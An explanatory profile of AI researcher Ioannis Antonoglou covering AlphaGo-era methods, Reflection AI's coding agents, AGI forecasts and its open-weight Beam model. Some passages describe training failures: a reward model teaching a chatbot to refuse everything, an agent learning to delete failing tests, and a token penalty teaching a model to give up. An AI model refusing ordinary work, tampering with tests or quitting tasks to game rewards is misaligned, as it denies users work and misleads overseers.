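# Ioannis Antonoglou on autonomous coding agents, open models and AI safety

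## Who is Ioannis Antonoglou, and what did he take from AlphaGo?

Ioannis Antonoglou is a Greek AI researcher who co-founded Reflection AI, an American company that trains large AI models, and is its president and chief technology officer. From 2012 to 2024 he worked at DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now part of Google. His work there included AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go, and its successors AlphaZero and MuZero. In interviews since then, he has talked mostly about agents and open-weight models. Agents are models that take many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser to finish a task. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, though the data and training code may stay private.

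His views matter partly because of that record and partly because he can act on them. Endeavor Greece, an organisation that supports entrepreneurs, reports in its profile *From AlphaGo to Autonomous Agents* that Reflection has raised $2.13 billion. He has an interest in promoting the methods he recommends, since the company's success depends on them.

Antonoglou grew up in Thessaloniki. The profile lists his first university as the Aristotle University there, but Endeavor Greece's podcast summary, *Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection AI* (2025), lists the National Technical University of Athens. According to both, he then studied at Edinburgh. He joined DeepMind in late 2012 as its 25th employee and the sixth member of its research team, and later earned a doctorate under David Silver, who led AlphaGo.

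His field was reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The first project he lists is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In early 2026 he told Turing Post, an AI newsletter, that DQN was the first agent to combine reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. After the game systems he moved to language models, which developers build in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes what the model does, often through reinforcement learning. Antonoglou's last job at DeepMind was to lead reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for Gemini, Google's main language model. RLHF is a form of post-training in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers.

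In 2024 he founded Reflection with Misha Laskin, another DeepMind researcher. They began with coding agents, which they saw as a route to superintelligence (AI that is better than the best people at most intellectual work). They later turned to general open-weight models, and the company released its first, Beam, in October 2026.

### How the three game systems learned

Go was hard for computers because nobody could write down what a good position looks like. In *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, a January 2025 podcast interview by Sequoia Capital, one of Reflection's investors, Antonoglou said that a chess program can count the pieces on each side and draw some conclusion about who is ahead. Professional Go players say they judge this by gut feeling. Go's size also made it harder. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80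 in chess, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess.

AlphaGo dealt with this by learning which moves were worth considering and which player was likely to win from a given position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes three stages of training.

The first used human games. A "policy network" learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong player had made. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not been trained on, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

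In the second stage the network played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the game ended, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm made every move the network had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This is crude because won games contain bad moves and lost games contain good ones, so the errors average out only over a great many games. Antonoglou still named credit assignment, which means working out which of many steps earned the final reward, as a central problem in training agents in 2026. Language model researchers now call each complete attempt at a task, here one game, a rollout. The improved network beat its predecessor, which was trained on human games, in more than 80% of games.

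The third stage produced a "value network", which predicts the winner from a position. The team first trained it on whole human games, but it memorised the results because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same outcome. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions through self-play, each from a different game.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible futures from the current position. At each step of an imagined game the search picks the move with the highest value of

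Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the imagined games through that move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore tries promising moves early, and their bonus u shrinks as it revisits them. Where an imagined line of play stops, the program scores the position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often.

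The 2016 version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Conference biographies such as London Tech Week's *Ioannis Antonoglou* call him a core architect of the system. The AlphaGo paper's statement of contributions lists him as one of eight people for the search and one of twelve for the neural networks.

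The next step was to drop the human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and after three days of self-play beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, as Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It has a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and an expected result v. The program plays both sides of a game, using search to choose each move, and at the end the rules of the game give the result z: −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

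(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here π stands for the proportions in which the search visited each move. The first term pulls the network's forecast towards what actually happened. The second pulls its first guess about moves towards the conclusion that the search reached after looking ahead.

Antonoglou considers the second term the main idea. A network with search plays better than the same network without it. If the network learns to imitate the searched moves, it becomes stronger, and searching with the stronger network gives still better moves to imitate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four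 hours of training on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search had to know what position each move would lead to. MuZero, which Antonoglou co-led, learned to predict the effects of moves instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model made of three functions. The first turns what the program observes into an internal state. The second takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value for each state. MuZero's search uses all three. The internal state only has to yield good predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not resemble the board. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it set what was then a record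 across 57 Atari games.

### What he carried over to language models

Antonoglou sees AlphaGo as an early example of how AI laboratories now work. The system trained first on human data, which he told Turing Post was "equivalent to pre-training", and then through reinforcement learning, "which is what we now call post-training". Human testers told the team what mistakes the system was making, and the project needed far more hardware than most researchers had in 2016.

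The parallel is fair for the order of training, but the human phase played a different part in each case. AlphaGo's human data came from the same game it would later be rewarded for winning, whereas pre-training covers text of every kind and supplies most of what a language model knows about the world. AlphaZero did without human games and ended up stronger, but nobody has shown a language model that can do without human text. Even in AlphaGo, reinforcement learning did not fully replace the human phase, since the human-trained policy network worked better inside the search than the stronger self-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

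He draws a second lesson from two moves in the match against Lee. At move 37 of game two, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, in the middle of empty space. It had estimated that only 1 in 10,000 human players would choose the move, according to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025). Antonoglou recalled that the team at first thought it was an error, and he used the word "hallucinated", which people now apply to language models that fluently state false things. The move turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo did make an error in game four, after Lee played a move it had not expected, move 78. It evaluated the move as a mistake by Lee and continued to show itself ahead, then replied badly and lost the game.

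AlphaGo produced an original idea and a serious misjudgement within days of each other, and its builders could not tell at a glance which was which. Antonoglou describes the team's mood before the match as "cautious optimism". AlphaGo led their table of computer players by a wide margin, but games against other programs had not exposed its weakness. He told Sequoia Capital that the only way to see where such systems break was "having, like, the best humans playing against them".

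After the match the team assembled a benchmark of these mistakes and tried several remedies. By his account, the most effective were a larger network with a better architecture, more self-play data, and finally AlphaZero's algorithm. He says AlphaZero "solved all the issues" that AlphaGo had with hallucinations, blind spots and robustness, but the published results do not establish this. Silver and colleagues report AlphaZero matches only against other programs, and AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 such games before Lee exposed its weakness. Antonoglou also points to AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that won all 60 of its online games against people. This is better evidence, but those players were trying to win quick games, not searching methodically for a flaw.

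Antonoglou thought the language-model agents of January 2025 lacked reliability above all. AlphaGo and its successors played at the highest level every time, while the agents produced an impressive result once in two attempts, or once in ten, and went wrong in the others. He wanted them to notice and correct their own mistakes, as people do.

He named two further gaps, planning and in-context learning. AlphaGo became stronger when it searched before moving, with no further training, and he expected language models to spend more computation thinking before they acted. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task or tool from a few examples or direct experience, without any change to its weights. The game systems were little help with this, since the rules of Go never change during a game.

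### Exact and judged rewards

The analogy is weakest on the reward. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, and checking the result takes almost no effort and gives the same answer whoever does it. Winning is also the only goal, so a system that gets better at earning the reward gets better at Go. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, but its training still relied on real game results and Atari scores.

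Most work on a computer has no such score. A market report can be accurate and useless, and two competent managers may disagree about whether it is any good. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that games are a test bed that misses much of a world that is "messy" and "unbounded". For language models, he proposed replacing the value network with a reward model (a second model that scores answers, in RLHF based on people's ratings) or with feedback from the language model itself. Either can be wrong. Training that optimises hard for an imperfect score will find answers that are scored too highly, and more computing power makes it better at finding them.

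The result Antonoglou most wants to reproduce is AlphaZero's. He said that a bigger network and more games always gave a better player, so that one could "effectively exchange compute for intelligence". This required setting up the problem in the right way, he said, which is most of the difficulty when the reward depends on judgment. The same difficulty applies to synthetic data, the training material that models generate themselves. He acknowledged that models had deteriorated when they were naively trained on whatever they produced. AlphaZero trained only on its own games without deteriorating, in large part because the rules of the game, rather than the network, determined who won.

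Antonoglou's partial answer is that developers control the digital world, which is noisy but "still contained". He therefore expects AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means an agent that can do on a computer what a person can do, to arrive well before equally capable robots. Developers can copy a software environment, reset it and run thousands of attempts side by side, much as DeepMind did with Go. This gives an agent plenty of practice, but developers still need a way to judge whether it did well. They also lack an equivalent of Lee Sedol, who exposed AlphaGo's blind spot by winning a game, and a flaw in a long piece of office work may show up months later or not at all.

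Planning may also carry over less well. In Go, MuZero's search matched one that had the exact rules, even with about a hundred times the search time used in training. On Atari, the gains from more search were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulated futures per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought errors in the learned model might be the reason.

Of all computer work, software development is closest to Go in this respect. A developer can compute at least part of the reward automatically by checking whether a program runs and passes its tests. The rest takes judgement, because code can pass every test and still not be what the person who asked for it wanted.

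## Why did he expect coding agents to lead to superintelligence, and how soon?

Developers can run and test software, so coding was a natural place for Antonoglou and Laskin to try what had worked in Go. They also expected coding agents to lead well beyond software. When Reflection announced itself on 7 March 2025, it presented them as the way to reach superintelligence in general.

### The two-step plan

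Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan in two steps. The company would build a superintelligent coding system, then use the same "blueprint" for all other work that people do on computers. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models and reinforcement learning are the essential building blocks of superintelligence.
2. A fully autonomous coding system requires breakthroughs such as advanced reasoning and repeated self-improvement.
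3. Those breakthroughs extend to other kinds of computer work.
4. Solving autonomous coding therefore opens the way to superintelligence.

The company defined superintelligence as an autonomous system that does "most cognitive work on a computer" and also finds better ways of doing it, as AlphaGo did with move 37. That is a lower standard than outperforming the best people at most intellectual work. A system that did most office work about as well as a competent employee and found a few improvements would arguably qualify. This makes the plan more plausible, but success would be a smaller achievement than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

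Antonoglou has stated this first premise more strongly than the company, which called the two methods essential. In *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile published by Sequoia Capital, Kosner quotes him, without giving a date, as saying that "all the necessary components to build a superintelligent agent" already exist. He also says that the simple mechanism of reinforcement learning, "if scaled correctly, gives rise to superintelligent behavior".

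The industry has since moved toward reinforcement learning. In early 2026 he told Turing Post that most leading models now relied heavily on it, including for reasoning, coding and tool use, and that this had vindicated Reflection's bet. Wide adoption shows that the method is useful, but not that it is enough to reach superintelligence.

The mechanism also has two requirements, which Laskin discussed in a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. First, the agent must sometimes succeed, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. Coding agents at the time completed about 13% of tasks in a standard test, and Laskin thought this was enough to start from.

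Second, there must be a way to recognise success. Laskin gave the example of a reward model whose training data shows a chatbot properly refusing some sensitive questions, but never properly answering one. The reward model may then always reward refusals, and the chatbot learns to refuse everything. Code is easier to judge, though its tests can miss mistakes too. The claim therefore depends heavily on the condition "if scaled correctly".

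Another argument for coding is that software agents act through code. An agent that writes programs can also move files, query a database or operate other applications. Antonoglou came close to this argument in early 2026, when he listed coding, tool use and agentic reasoning as the main abilities of an agent and said "those all fit within coding". This explains how an agent can act, but not how it decides what to do. For example, a short script can refund 500 customers, but deciding who is owed a refund may be the hard part.

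The third premise is the weakest. Reflection AI wrote that coding abilities "seamlessly transfer" to other computer tasks, but offered no experiment to support this. Some habits probably transfer, such as planning, checking results and going back after a mistake. But the automatic tests used to score code do not work for something like a legal memo. The company would need another way to judge the work in each new field, and finding one may be harder than reusing the rest of the blueprint. By early 2026, Reflection had moved on to a general model, of which coding was only one part, without first building a superintelligent coding system.

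### Asimov and the missing context

At Reflection's launch, its investor Sequoia Capital expected agents that would do engineering jobs from start to finish. Sequoia's *Partnering with Reflection* lists examples such as restructuring old code without breaking what depends on it, writing and running tests, and fixing security holes. Reflection's first product, Asimov, instead answers engineers' questions about their own company's software. Reflection released it to selected teams in July 2025 as a "code research agent".

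Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov* explains the choice. According to research the company cites, engineers working on large codebases spend only about a tenth of their time writing code, and can spend as much as 70% understanding and designing it. Reflection also argued that an agent must understand code extremely well before it can write it extremely well.

Asimov reads a company's code, design documents, discussions on GitHub (a site where developers store and review code) and chat history. When an engineer asks a question, many small agents called retrievers search this material. Each can process a large amount of text. They pass what they find to one larger agent, the combiner, which reasons over this much shorter selection and writes the answer. Engineers can also tell Asimov to remember facts about their system, and the company controls who may edit these memories.

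Reflection did not yet have a base model of its own. The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov* reports that the agent ran on open-source models, which Reflection had trained further with reinforcement learning on synthetic and human-labelled data.

Antonoglou said of Asimov, "We've built something like Deep Research, but it's for your engineering systems" (SiliconANGLE, *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code*, 2025). Deep Research is a Google agent that reads hundreds of web pages and writes a report. Antonoglou added that big engineering teams store much of their knowledge outside the code.

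Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a payment system, and the agent removes a two-second delay before the system retries failed payments. The system still works and passes every test. But the team had added the delay after a bank complained about duplicate charges, and the only record of this is a three-year-old chat. A more intelligent agent without access to that chat could easily make the same mistake.

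Antonoglou still held this view in early 2026, after coding agents had improved a great deal. He told Turing Post that one of their main limitations was that they lack "all the context that your engineers have". He is probably right, though it is hard to say how this limitation compares with weak reasoning or poor reliability. Giving an agent more documents helps only if it can tell which are out of date, and some knowledge isn't written down. According to SiliconANGLE, Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, called Asimov promising but unproven and worried about an agent that reads colleagues' private messages.

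Reflection ran a blind comparison with rival tools and reported that maintainers of large open-source projects preferred Asimov's answers. It published no sample size or scoring method, and the figures in the press do not match its own, so the result is weak evidence on whether the extra context helped.

The missing-context claim also complicates the two-step plan. Practice on more coding tasks will not teach a model why a particular team added a delay. The agent has to find that kind of context in each company, whether the work is coding, accounting or customer service. If Antonoglou is right about context, Asimov's system for finding and combining information may be more useful for other office work than its skill with code.

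### Credit assignment over long tasks

In early 2026, Antonoglou said the reinforcement learning research that interested him most was on the problem of scale. He wanted to get credit assignment right so that an agent can "take many, many steps and still learn effectively from that".

Suppose an agent spends 500 steps fixing a bug. It opens files, runs commands, edits code and submits the result. The reward R is 1 if the fix works and 0 if it does not, and the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts. A simple training method compares each result with this average and applies the same adjustment to every step:

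adjustment = R − 0.2.

After a success, all 500 steps get +0.8 and become more likely. After a failure, all 500 get −0.2 and become less likely.

Suppose one decision matters far more than the others. At step 40 the agent chooses between two ways of fixing the bug, and picks each half the time. The better one leads to success in 30% of attempts and the worse one in 10%. When the agent chooses the worse one and fails, training discourages the 460 competent steps that followed as strongly as the choice itself.

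Telling them apart requires averaging over many attempts. The gap between 30% and 10% becomes distinguishable from chance (at two standard errors) after about 60 attempts, or 30,000 steps. Detecting a choice that changes the success rate by one percentage point takes more than 25,000 attempts, because halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed to detect it. Most choices in a long task probably have small effects like this.

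Longer tasks also make rewards rarer. If each step has a 1% risk of a fatal error, the agent completes all 500 steps in 0.7% of attempts. If the risk is 0.1%, it completes them in 61%. Real agents do better than this when they notice and fix their mistakes, which is one reason Antonoglou cares so much about self-correction.

One of several partial solutions is a value network like AlphaGo's, which could estimate the chance of success after each step. If the estimate falls from 20% to 10% at step 40, training can penalize that step rather than the later ones. But the estimates may be wrong, especially in software projects, where an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

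Developers can also save the computer's state at step 40 and run many continuations from each choice. This gives a cleaner comparison but uses much more computing power. They can also reward intermediate results, such as the number of tests that pass, but the agent may then learn to delete the tests it fails.

Antonoglou did not describe Reflection's own approach in detail and said he could not yet share some of the company's research. He did say that owning the whole training process lets Reflection design pre-training with later reinforcement learning in mind. That might make early successes more common and rewards less scarce, but it would not by itself show which of the 500 steps led to a success.

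### What he means by AGI, and when he expects it

Antonoglou told Turing Post that he sees AGI as "something quite concrete", an agent that operates a computer's software and "can really do what a human can do". He compared it to a productivity tool that lets people do much more with their computers. Under this definition, the agent does not have to do physical work or beat the best people. The definition also doesn't specify which human the agent must match, or on how long a task. Matching a new employee on an afternoon's work is much easier than matching an experienced engineer on a six-month project.

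He said "we actually have most of the ingredients" for AGI in this sense, and "I don't think we need massive breakthroughs". He expected better engineering and better combinations of existing methods to be enough. He thought the field might need new architectures or learning algorithms for "some other things", which he did not name.

This is hard to test because he also lists credit assignment among the unsolved problems. If someone finds a much better way to learn from tasks of thousands of steps, researchers might disagree about whether it is a breakthrough or just a better method. Antonoglou acknowledged that people make this distinction differently.

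He did not give a date for AGI or superintelligence. He said that the waves of progress he had seen since 2011 made him "extremely bullish on what we can achieve in the next five years", which runs to early 2031, but he did not predict that AGI would arrive by then. A year earlier he had told Sequoia Capital that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had shown AGI to be "a matter of years", and that most people now thought it was a few years away. He gave no specific date in that interview either.

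Antonoglou did forecast narrower developments in the interview with Sequoia Capital, published on 28 January 2025. Two of the forecasts concern SWE-bench, a test in which agents try to fix real problems reported by users of open-source software.

| What he expected | When, from January 2025 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pass 50% on SWE-bench | One to three years | January 2028 |
| Agents reach 90% on SWE-bench | Three to five years | January 2030 |
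| Language models have their "AlphaZero moment" | Within five years | January 2030 |

The first forecast was too cautious. In December 2024, a month before the podcast came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the test that software engineers had checked. Antonoglou may have recorded the interview earlier, and he did not specify a version of the test. He gave the need for reliable agents as his reason for caution. But an agent that succeeds in half its attempts can score 50%, so the test did not require the consistency he admired in AlphaGo.

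He used "AlphaZero moment" to mean the point at which more computing power translates directly into more intelligence "without human intervention". He considered ChatGPT's release the equivalent of AlphaGo. He also expected developers to start running out of new text within a year or two, but thought synthetic data would take over so smoothly that "no one realizes it". Of his dated forecasts, the AlphaZero moment bears most directly on superintelligence, and its deadline is about three years away. It will be hard to judge whether the forecast has come true, because people still choose the tasks, build the training environments and decide what counts as success.

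Laskin gave the most specific estimate of any of Reflection's founders. In the 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said the field was "three or so years away from something that resembles a digital AGI", which points to about 2027. He meant an agent that combines the breadth of a language model with AlphaGo's depth of skill. This definition is more demanding than Antonoglou's, and Antonoglou did not repeat the date in either of his interviews.

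Progress on coding tests supports Antonoglou's optimism about where coding agents are heading. During 2024, agents went from solving about 13% of SWE-bench tasks to solving more than 70% of its checked subset. But each task is a single repair, and most jobs consist of many such tasks. If a project needed 20 repairs in a row and an agent had a 90% chance of completing each one, it would finish the project unaided about 12% of the time.

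Laskin called this problem error accumulation, and it is a good reason to expect whole jobs to take longer to automate than single tasks. An agent could meet Antonoglou's definition of AGI on tasks that take an afternoon well before it could do an employee's job for months.

Antonoglou expects engineering and better versions of known methods to close that gap. The most direct test of this will be whether agents' success rate on long tasks keeps rising.

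## Why does he want frontier models to be open, and what has Reflection released?

Antonoglou and Laskin originally wanted to focus on reinforcement learning and build on base models that other companies had trained. Antonoglou told Turing Post in early 2026 that they changed course because reinforcement learning at the frontier needs "an extremely powerful base model". A weak one succeeds too rarely to learn much. The leading American labs keep their best weights private, so Reflection needed a strong open model from someone else.

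Meta's Llama series was the obvious candidate, but when Llama 4 came out in April 2025, a month after Reflection's public launch, Antonoglou thought it was not particularly strong. He concluded that the West had no open base model good enough for reinforcement learning at scale, and that only Reflection could build one. In October 2025 the company raised more than $2 billion to pay for computing power, and it set out to train its own model from scratch.

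China already had strong open models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) lists DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) and Kimi K2 (July 2025) among the key releases. A team that only wanted a good starting point could have used one of them. Antonoglou didn't because he thought it was important in itself that "there is a general open model in the West", and nobody had built one.

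He also says that openness was part of the company from the start. By his account, investors backed Reflection for two equally important ideas, reinforcement learning and open models, and Llama 3 had already shown them how useful an open model could be. The early public descriptions of the company emphasized other things. In 2024 Sequoia Capital introduced the founders as training "the most reliable models for developers building agentic workflows". The investor Lightspeed's description from March 2025, which the Turing Post interviewer read out to Antonoglou, mentions reinforcement learning, autonomous coding and superintelligence. Reflection's own plan from that month was to start with coding and move on to other computer work, and openness was not one of its steps. The founders may well have made the case for openness to investors in private, but it seems to have become central to their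 public statements only once they needed a base model of their own.

### Research, sovereignty and a way to pay for it

Besides safety, Antonoglou gives three reasons for opening frontier models. One is that science advances faster when researchers share their results, so that others can test and build on them. DeepMind published its work on AlphaGo and its successors, but he complains that the big labs stopped publishing after ChatGPT. He thinks universities need a frontier model they can take apart.

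Reflection's engineers, for example, did not have to invent a design for the expert layers in Beam, which largely follow one that DeepSeek published. But closed labs can read the same papers and give nothing back, so openness may speed up the whole field without helping the open labs catch up. Antonoglou's claim to Turing Post that being open "doesn't actually slow you down" is harder to show.

Reflection AI compares its approach to Linux, the open-source operating system, but outside improvements are harder to incorporate into a model. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can send the fix back for the next version, whereas someone who improves a copy of Beam creates a separate model that Reflection cannot simply merge into its next one. Reflection can still learn from that person's methods and bug reports.

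His second reason is sovereignty, which he defines as "absolute control" over one's AI. A company or government that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep its data private. No supplier can then withdraw or change the model. Laskin went further when Reflection previewed Beam, saying that "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). That is too strong, since Google owns Gemini without opening it, and a developer can license private weights to a single customer. Laskin's claim is closer to right for most organisations, which cannot train a frontier model or negotiate such a licence.

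Someone who downloads a model's weights still depends on other companies. Beam's weights take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so running them requires expensive chips. The owner must also rely on Reflection or a competitor for the next model. Chinese open models offer the same technical control, so Reflection's advantage has to come from customers who will not use a Chinese model. Some clearly exist. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that Reflection agreed in May to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

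The third reason is commercial. Antonoglou thinks open models have fallen behind mainly because their developers "haven't found a commercial engine to support them". He cites Chinese labs as proof that a company can give away its weights and still make money. The evidence is mixed. In an article on an American open model that came out before Beam, VentureBeat reported that Chinese companies had begun to turn back towards proprietary models. Other companies have started to put conditions on their weights. Meta requires larger companies that sell access to its latest open model to sign a separate agreement, and Amazon released its open model under a revenue-sharing licence.

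Reflection released Beam under Apache 2.0, a licence without such conditions, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the model without paying the company. Reflection therefore has to earn its money from hosting, support and contracts with governments and large firms, while rivals can host the same model. Forlini lists deals to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion and the cloud provider Nebius $1 billion for compute, together more than three times what Reflection raised in October 2025. Reflection's hosted service was free when Beam was released, with no price set yet, so it is too early to know whether this business model works.

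Turing Post's interviewer left the conversation "more skeptical than I expected" and asked where the results were. The interviewer argued that training a base model and then applying reinforcement learning was the slowest route available, and that Reflection had no clear product to sell in the meantime. Antonoglou replied that it was "all hands on deck" to build the model and that applications would follow. The concern about speed was justified, as FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted in August 2026 that Reflection had long since missed its early-2026 targets.

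Meanwhile, other Western companies were also producing open models. The San Francisco company Arcee released a 399-billion-parameter reasoning model under Apache 2.0. Thinking Machines Lab unveiled its first model, Inkling, in July, and Nvidia had its Nemotron series. None of these models matched the leading Chinese ones, which supports Antonoglou's view that the West was behind. But they count against his claim that Reflection was the only company able to do something about it.

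### How Reflection built Beam

Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Beam, which the company describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token, the short piece of text a model reads or writes at one step.

This is possible because Beam is a "mixture of experts". Like most language models, Beam passes each token through a series of layers. Of its 52 layers, 49 include 256 small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The other 248 aren't used for that token, which saves computation, but they must stay in memory because the next token may need them.

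The router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn very little. Reflection corrects this by slightly raising the scores of underused experts and lowering the scores of busy ones. It makes these corrections smaller as training goes on, because large ones can destabilise a router that has already settled. By the end of pre-training, the busiest expert was handling only 4% more than an equal share.

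Pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique and the rest repeats. About 35% of the training data was code, 35% English web text and 24% science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

Before the main run, the researchers tried each proposed change on a series of smaller models. They measured how much computing power the old recipe would have needed to reach the same result, and treated a difference of less than 5% as noise. These tests used little computing power and helped avoid mistakes that would have wasted much more. The full model performed about as well as expected from the smaller ones.

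Reinforcement learning then took another four weeks, on about 10,500 chips. Beam made more than 100 million rollouts, or practice attempts, with 110,000 running at a time. In a simpler system, training can't continue until the slowest attempt in each batch finishes, so chips sit idle. Reflection ran training and practice separately, and took 12 seconds to send updated weights to the copies of the model making the attempts. The drawback is that the model learns partly from attempts by slightly older versions of itself.

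Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the run used nearly one million training environments. It averaged roughly 100 attempts per environment, far too few to detect a choice with a small effect on a single task. So Beam has to pick up small improvements by learning habits that help across many tasks.

Reflection reports that scores were still rising when the run ended, with "no sign of a plateau". Antonoglou would have hoped for this, given his view that AlphaZero turned computing power into skill. But this was one run, measured on tests the company chose, and scores can keep rising even when each further point takes much more computing power than the last.

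The company had claimed earlier that coding skills transfer to other work. Pogorelec reports that Beam got better at web browsing during a training phase that included no browsing tasks, which is some evidence of transfer, at least between kinds of agent work. But Reflection's researchers also prepared separate training tasks for web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use, which suggests that they expected coding practice would not be enough.

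### What it published and what it kept

Anyone can download Beam's weights. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that Reflection also released its post-training recipes. The technical report gives the architecture, the main training settings and many details of how Reflection filtered its data. This is much more than OpenAI or Anthropic publish about their leading models.

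Reflection does not appear to have released the training data. It gives the size of each category of data and says its web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from third-party providers. It processed these pages with its proprietary software. Another lab could copy much of the method but could not rebuild the same dataset from this description.

Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. By that standard Beam is open-weight. The distinction makes little difference for sovereignty, because a bank can run and adapt Beam without knowing which web pages it was trained on. It matters more for research, because scientists can study how Beam behaves and train it further but cannot repeat the pre-training with one source removed,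 or check for themselves whether test questions were in the data. Antonoglou argues that science needs others to validate results, which would be a reason to release the data too.

### The token penalty

Reflection's main selling point for Beam is that it needs fewer tokens to finish a task. During reinforcement learning, the company penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, asked Antonoglou what the model had lost as a result. "You don't give up anything", he replied. "You just penalize it in terms of how many tokens it can use." He said the difficulty is that a model trained this way "naively" will "just learn to not solve the task".

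An invented example shows why. Suppose a model earns 1 for solving a task and loses 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens it writes. A serious attempt takes 30,000 tokens and so costs 0.3. If the model succeeds with probability p, its average reward for trying is

p − 0.3.

A model that gives up immediately writes almost nothing and scores about 0. If it succeeds 20% of the time when it tries, it averages −0.1, so training teaches it to give up. Trying scores better than giving up once the success rate is above 30%, and at 60% the average is +0.3.

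Giving up is also hard to unlearn, because a model that has stopped attempting a task has no successes to learn from. Its success rate therefore never rises above the break-even point.

Antonoglou's solution was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which the model learns to solve the task and be brief about it. More training can raise the success rate and teach the model to do the same work in fewer tokens. If the attempt in the example took only 10,000 tokens, trying would be better than giving up at any success rate above 10%. But the extra training only helps if the model keeps trying for long enough to improve. Two ways to ensure this are to introduce the token penalty late or to penalize only successful attempts. With the second method, the model in the example would average 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for trying even at a 20% success rate, which is better than giving up.

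"You don't give up anything" is probably too optimistic. Suppose another 10,000 tokens of checking would raise the model's success rate from 60% to 65%. The checking would add 0.05 to the average reward, but the penalty for the extra tokens would subtract 0.1, so the model learns to skip it. That may be sensible for routine work but bad for a customer who badly needs the right answer. Comparing Beam with the same model trained without the penalty would show how much it loses this way.

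### How good is Beam?

Reflection claims that Beam needs three to four times less computation than comparable models. It estimates this with a simple formula:

compute per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated.

The formula includes a 2 because each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. If a rival with 40 billion active parameters wrote 20,000 tokens to fix a bug and Beam wrote 10,000, the rival would use about 3.4 times as much computation. The longer answer accounts for a factor of 2, and the larger number of active parameters accounts for a factor of about 1.7.

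As Pogorelec points out, the formula leaves out prompt processing, attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and the overhead of running a service. These can be large for coding agents, which may read a hundred files to change ten lines. Reflection calls the figure approximate and does not present it as a measure of cost. The comparison group also varies, from "many models of its class" in the technical report to Western rivals in Forlini's account of the company's claim.

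Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and cited the testing company Artificial Analysis in support. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026), the company gave its early impression that Beam was one of the most token-efficient open models it had seen "for its level of intelligence". The post does not mention DeepSeek, which is also missing from Reflection's chart comparing scores with tokens used.

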